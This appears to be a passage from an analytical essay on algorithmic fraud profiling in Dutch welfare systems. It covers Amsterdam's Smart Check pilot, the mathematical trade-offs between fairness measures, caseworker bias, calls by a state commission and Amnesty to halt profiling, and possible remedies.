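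It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot's results only with caseworkers' earlier results for different applicants.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but he could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. In October 2023 the city government still called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out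 of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

Part of the trouble with reweighting was mathematical. Suppose two groups have 1,000 claimants each, with 200 incorrect claims in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, a model finds 75% of the incorrect claims and flags 10% of the people with correct claims.

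| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 150 | 75 |
| Flagged wrongly | 80 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate (incorrect claims missed) | 25% | 25% |
| False discovery rate | 35% | 55% |

The model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but a flag is much less reliable in group B. To lower B's false discovery rate to 35% while still finding 75 incorrect claims, the model could wrongly flag only 40 people in that group. The false positive rate would then be 4.4% in group B and 10% in group A, giving honest people in A reason to complain.

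The same thing happens with other numbers. Write p for a group's base rate, FPR for its false positive rate and FNR for its false negative rate. Then:

wrong flags ÷ correct flags = [FPR × (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − FNR) × p]

If FPR and FNR are the same in both groups, only p can differ on the right-hand side. Groups with different p therefore have different ratios of wrong flags to correct ones, and so different false discovery rates. The only exceptions are models that never flag anyone wrongly or never flag anyone correctly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

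A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, although the proof rules out closing them all completely. If the model in the example found 90% of incorrect claims and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest people, the false discovery rates would be about 4% and 9%. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 5, with the other two rates still equal. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

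The pilot failed because a correction that worked on old cases did not work on new ones. The proof does not explain this failure either, because Amsterdam was trying to equalise only one measure, which is always mathematically possible. The city could, for instance, have set a separate threshold for each nationality, though that would have meant treating applicants differently because of their nationality.

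### The caseworkers were biased too

Amsterdam also ran its bias test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The original model had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging men and non-Dutch nationals more often. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased.

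Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept because many of the objections to Smart Check also apply to caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and added that her group had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

The finding about nationality needs some caution because investigators decided which flags were wrong. Suppose caseworkers flag 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 flags in each group are unfounded. If investigators are more suspicious of foreigners and wrongly judge ten of the unfounded non-Dutch flags to be justified, the records will show 50 mistakes against Dutch applicants and 40 against non-Dutch applicants, making the caseworkers appear biased against the Dutch. The same problem could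 have distorted the pilot's results, which also showed more wrongful flags for Dutch applicants. To rule it out, the city would have needed investigators who did not know the applicants' nationality.

### The case for ending risk profiling

In May 2026 a Dutch state commission, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, called on the government to stop current and planned uses of data-driven profiling. Its report, *Principes voor profilering* ("Principles for profiling"), makes three main claims. Past records contain earlier discrimination, which models can reproduce and feedback loops can strengthen. Agencies have rarely shown that profiling works better than the alternatives. Officials present profiling as a technical matter, but choosing to treat citizens differently without concrete suspicion is a political decision, and those citizens had little chance to influence it.

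The commission also warns that several systems may single out the same people, which tests of a single system cannot detect. If five agencies each checked a random 10% of the population, fewer than one person in 100 would face three or more checks. If all five used similar risk profiles, the same 10% might face five checks each. Every agency could consider its own system proportionate even though some people were checked almost constantly. The commission therefore wants one central supervisor to assess the combined effect.

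NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the proposal by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme as a temporary halt. An agency that wanted to resume profiling would first have to show that it was necessary, proportionate and free of discriminatory effects. The commission also supports collecting data to measure inequality. In its final report, it concluded more broadly that the rights in the first article of the Dutch constitution are violated in practice. On 10 June, the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (Beckerman, 2026) asked the government to carry out the recommendations on profiling.

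Amnesty International goes further and wants a permanent ban in policing, migration and social security. Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which draws on 133 academic publications, covers handwritten rules as well as machine learning, so the ban would include a formula like DUO's. The ban would apply even if a person made the final decision, because the unequal treatment begins when the system selects someone for scrutiny.

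Amnesty argues that nobody can measure a person's risk of committing fraud. Records mix fraud with honest mistakes and reflect unequal enforcement, and correlations in them may have no causal basis. Amnesty also objects on moral grounds that investigating people because they resemble past offenders is stereotyping, even if the prediction is accurate for the group. On this view, a higher success rate than random selection cannot justify the practice.

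#### The dispute over random samples

Amnesty also objects to using random samples to justify a risk profile, as Algorithm Audit does when it tests whether a trait predicts misuse. Amnesty argues that random selection does not correct investigators' prejudice or the social inequality that can affect who makes mistakes. Algorithm Audit replied that its standard also requires a "clear and substantive relationship" between the trait and the risk. Amnesty considers this too vague and wants a tested theory of cause and effect.

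Amnesty is right that a correlation in a random sample does not make it fair to use a trait. But a random sample can show that an agency is wrong about a group, which is a good reason to take one. The demand for a causal theory may also be too strict. Unanswered letters could be a useful sign of an incorrect claim without causing the error. Such a link can weaken when circumstances change, so an agency that relies on it has to keep testing it.

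#### Would random checks work better?

The commission recommends replacing profiling with random checks or checks on everyone, which are easier to explain and do not single out a group. Commission member Sennay Ghebreab, a computer scientist, told the University of Amsterdam that research shows random sampling is at least as effective as profiling. He also argued that success should be measured by justice and public trust as well as the number of fraudsters caught.

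If effectiveness means finding errors, the claim is doubtful for benefit checks. The commission cites an article by William Press on searches for a rare offender. Suppose there is one offender among 100 people, with a 50% chance that he is one of ten suspicious people and a 50% chance that he is one of the other 90. If inspectors keep no record of whom they have checked, they need an average of 100 checks to find him, whether they choose people at random or in proportion to their risk. Choosing by risk is no faster because they keep checking the same ten people.

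However, a benefits office keeps records, so it can avoid checking anyone twice. If it checked the ten riskiest people first, it would need about 31 checks on average, compared with about 51 in random order. DUO's targeted checks also found misuse far more often than its random ones.

Random checks could spread the burden of investigations more equally but also make it much larger. Suppose investigations would find an error in 7% of all applications in Amsterdam and in 45% of those caseworkers choose to investigate. To find 45 errors, the city would need to investigate 100 applications chosen by caseworkers or about 640 chosen at random. It would investigate 55 people without finding an error if caseworkers chose, and almost 600 if the choice were random.

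A city could accept finding fewer errors, or make the checks less intrusive. Checking everyone is bearable if it means comparing each application with a tax record. Until 2007, Amsterdam checked everyone by visiting every applicant's home, which treated them equally but in a way few applicants would want back.

The commission's better argument is that profiling may weaken deterrence. If people outside the profile learn that nobody checks them, some may become less careful or start to cheat. The extra errors could outweigh those that profiling finds. Researchers have shown that this can happen in theory, but the size of the effect in a benefits system would depend on how much people know about the checks and how they respond.

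### The case for models that can be inspected

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein, makes the best-known argument for algorithms. They start from the point that discrimination by people is hard to prove, because people can hide their reasons or not know them. A model's designers have to choose which outcome to predict, which inputs to use and which cases to train it on. If the law requires organisations to keep records of these choices, investigators can examine the records, change an applicant's details and run the model again. They can't repeat a caseworker's decision with only the applicant's sex changed and be sure that nothing else was different.

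Their conclusion depends on outsiders having access to the records, so it does not support secret systems. It is also comparative, in that a biased model may still be an improvement if the official it replaces is more biased and harder to correct.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) agrees that bias is easier to measure in a central automated system than in many separate human decisions. But he argues that a system can treat groups equally and still be unjust, for example if nobody can appeal against its accusations. An organisation that passes a bias audit may also escape questions about whether its software works at all.

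Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote a report on the subject for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she concluded that fairness measures can show the size of a difference but not whether it is justified. She also warned that there are many ways to make two numbers equal. For example, a city can equalise wrongful investigations of migrants and Dutch people by wrongly investigating fewer migrants or more Dutch people. Weerts thinks careful profiling could work in some cases, but doubts it would be worth the cost of all the necessary experts.

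### Which arguments the Amsterdam result supports

The pilot supports the commission's claim that technical corrections are not enough, since the correction failed in use even though Amsterdam had good intentions, expert advice and a standard method. But this was one trial of one method, with a threshold that was probably wrong, so it does not show that every correction will fail.

Amsterdam's experience also supports the demand that agencies prove a system works before relying on it. Smart Check appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, but that advantage disappeared with real applicants. However, the city never compared the model with random checks, so the result does not show that random checks would have done better.

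The pilot provides little evidence about feedback loops, because it lasted only a few months and the city did not retrain the model on the results. It also did not test whether fraud is impossible to predict. The model's training label was whether an application deserved investigation, and a model with a better label or more information might have done better. The moral objection to profiling, that it is wrong to investigate people because of group statistics, would have applied even if the pilot had succeeded.

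That objection also applies to much of what caseworkers do. An official who sends an application to investigators because it "looks like" earlier fraud cases is using an unwritten profile. In its account of the Amsterdam project, Amnesty mentions that the model was no more effective than caseworkers, but not that the caseworkers were biased. A ban on formal profiles would fully protect people only if the city also required its staff to check everyone, check at random, or act on concrete evidence, such as a payslip that contradicts the application.

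This evidence supports the claim by Kleinberg and his co-authors that models are easier to inspect than human decisions. The city measured Smart Check's bias before using it. Privacy law prevented the city from giving journalists individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote its own tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. This required trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results, but outsiders still learned far more than they usually do about human decisions.

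Amsterdam's experience gives less support to the claim that models are easier to correct than people. The city failed to correct Smart Check, but it could switch the model off so that it no longer affected anyone. The city has no equally simple way to remove its caseworkers' bias.

### Remedies for each cause

The table lists the main remedies for each cause and whether anyone has used them in a live system discussed here.

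| Cause | Possible remedy | Tried in a live system? |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced labels | Have staff judge cases again without seeing names or group | No |
| Unrepresentative training cases | Train on randomly chosen cases | No, though researchers have done it with US tax data |
| Proxies for protected traits | Remove inputs | Yes, in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, and disparities remained |
| Differences between groups in past data | Reweight the cases | Yes, in Amsterdam, where the bias reversed |
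| Feedback from earlier checks or patrols | Count findings per check, or correct for the number of patrols | No, only in simulations |
| An objective that burdens one group | Change the prediction target | Tested on health and tax records; the US tax authority announced changes to its selection in 2023 |
| Savings that ignore harm to claimants | Make the agency pay for wrongful decisions | Partly, since governments have paid compensation, but years later |
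| Any of these | Stop using the system | Yes, in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Los Angeles |

Organisations have mostly tried remedies that change the model and leave the rest of the process alone. Deleting an input or reweighting a data set takes a few people and some computing time. Judging thousands of cases again, or investigating people at random, takes more staff and may mean troubling claimants who have done nothing suspicious. As a result, the remedies that address the source of the bias most directly are often the least tested.

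Stopping a system is also a remedy, and its effects should be measured. The Dutch probation service stopped using its risk algorithm, OxRec, after a critical inspection report in 2026. Whether this makes its decisions fairer depends on how staff now judge the people OxRec would have assessed.

There is little other experience to draw on. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent researchers have evaluated few public systems in actual use. A non-binding Dutch standard for profiling algorithms, released in draft for consultation in March 2026, would call for a practical trial and an independent audit before an agency introduces such an algorithm.

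A better trial than Amsterdam's would divide new applications at random into three sets. Caseworkers would choose whom to investigate in the first set, a model in the second and a lottery in the third. Investigators would not know how anyone had been chosen and, as far as possible, would not see the applicant's name or nationality. They would also investigate a random sample of the people who weren't chosen, to find out what each method had missed. The city could then compare how many errors each method found, how many honest people it led investigators to examine and which groups those people belonged to.
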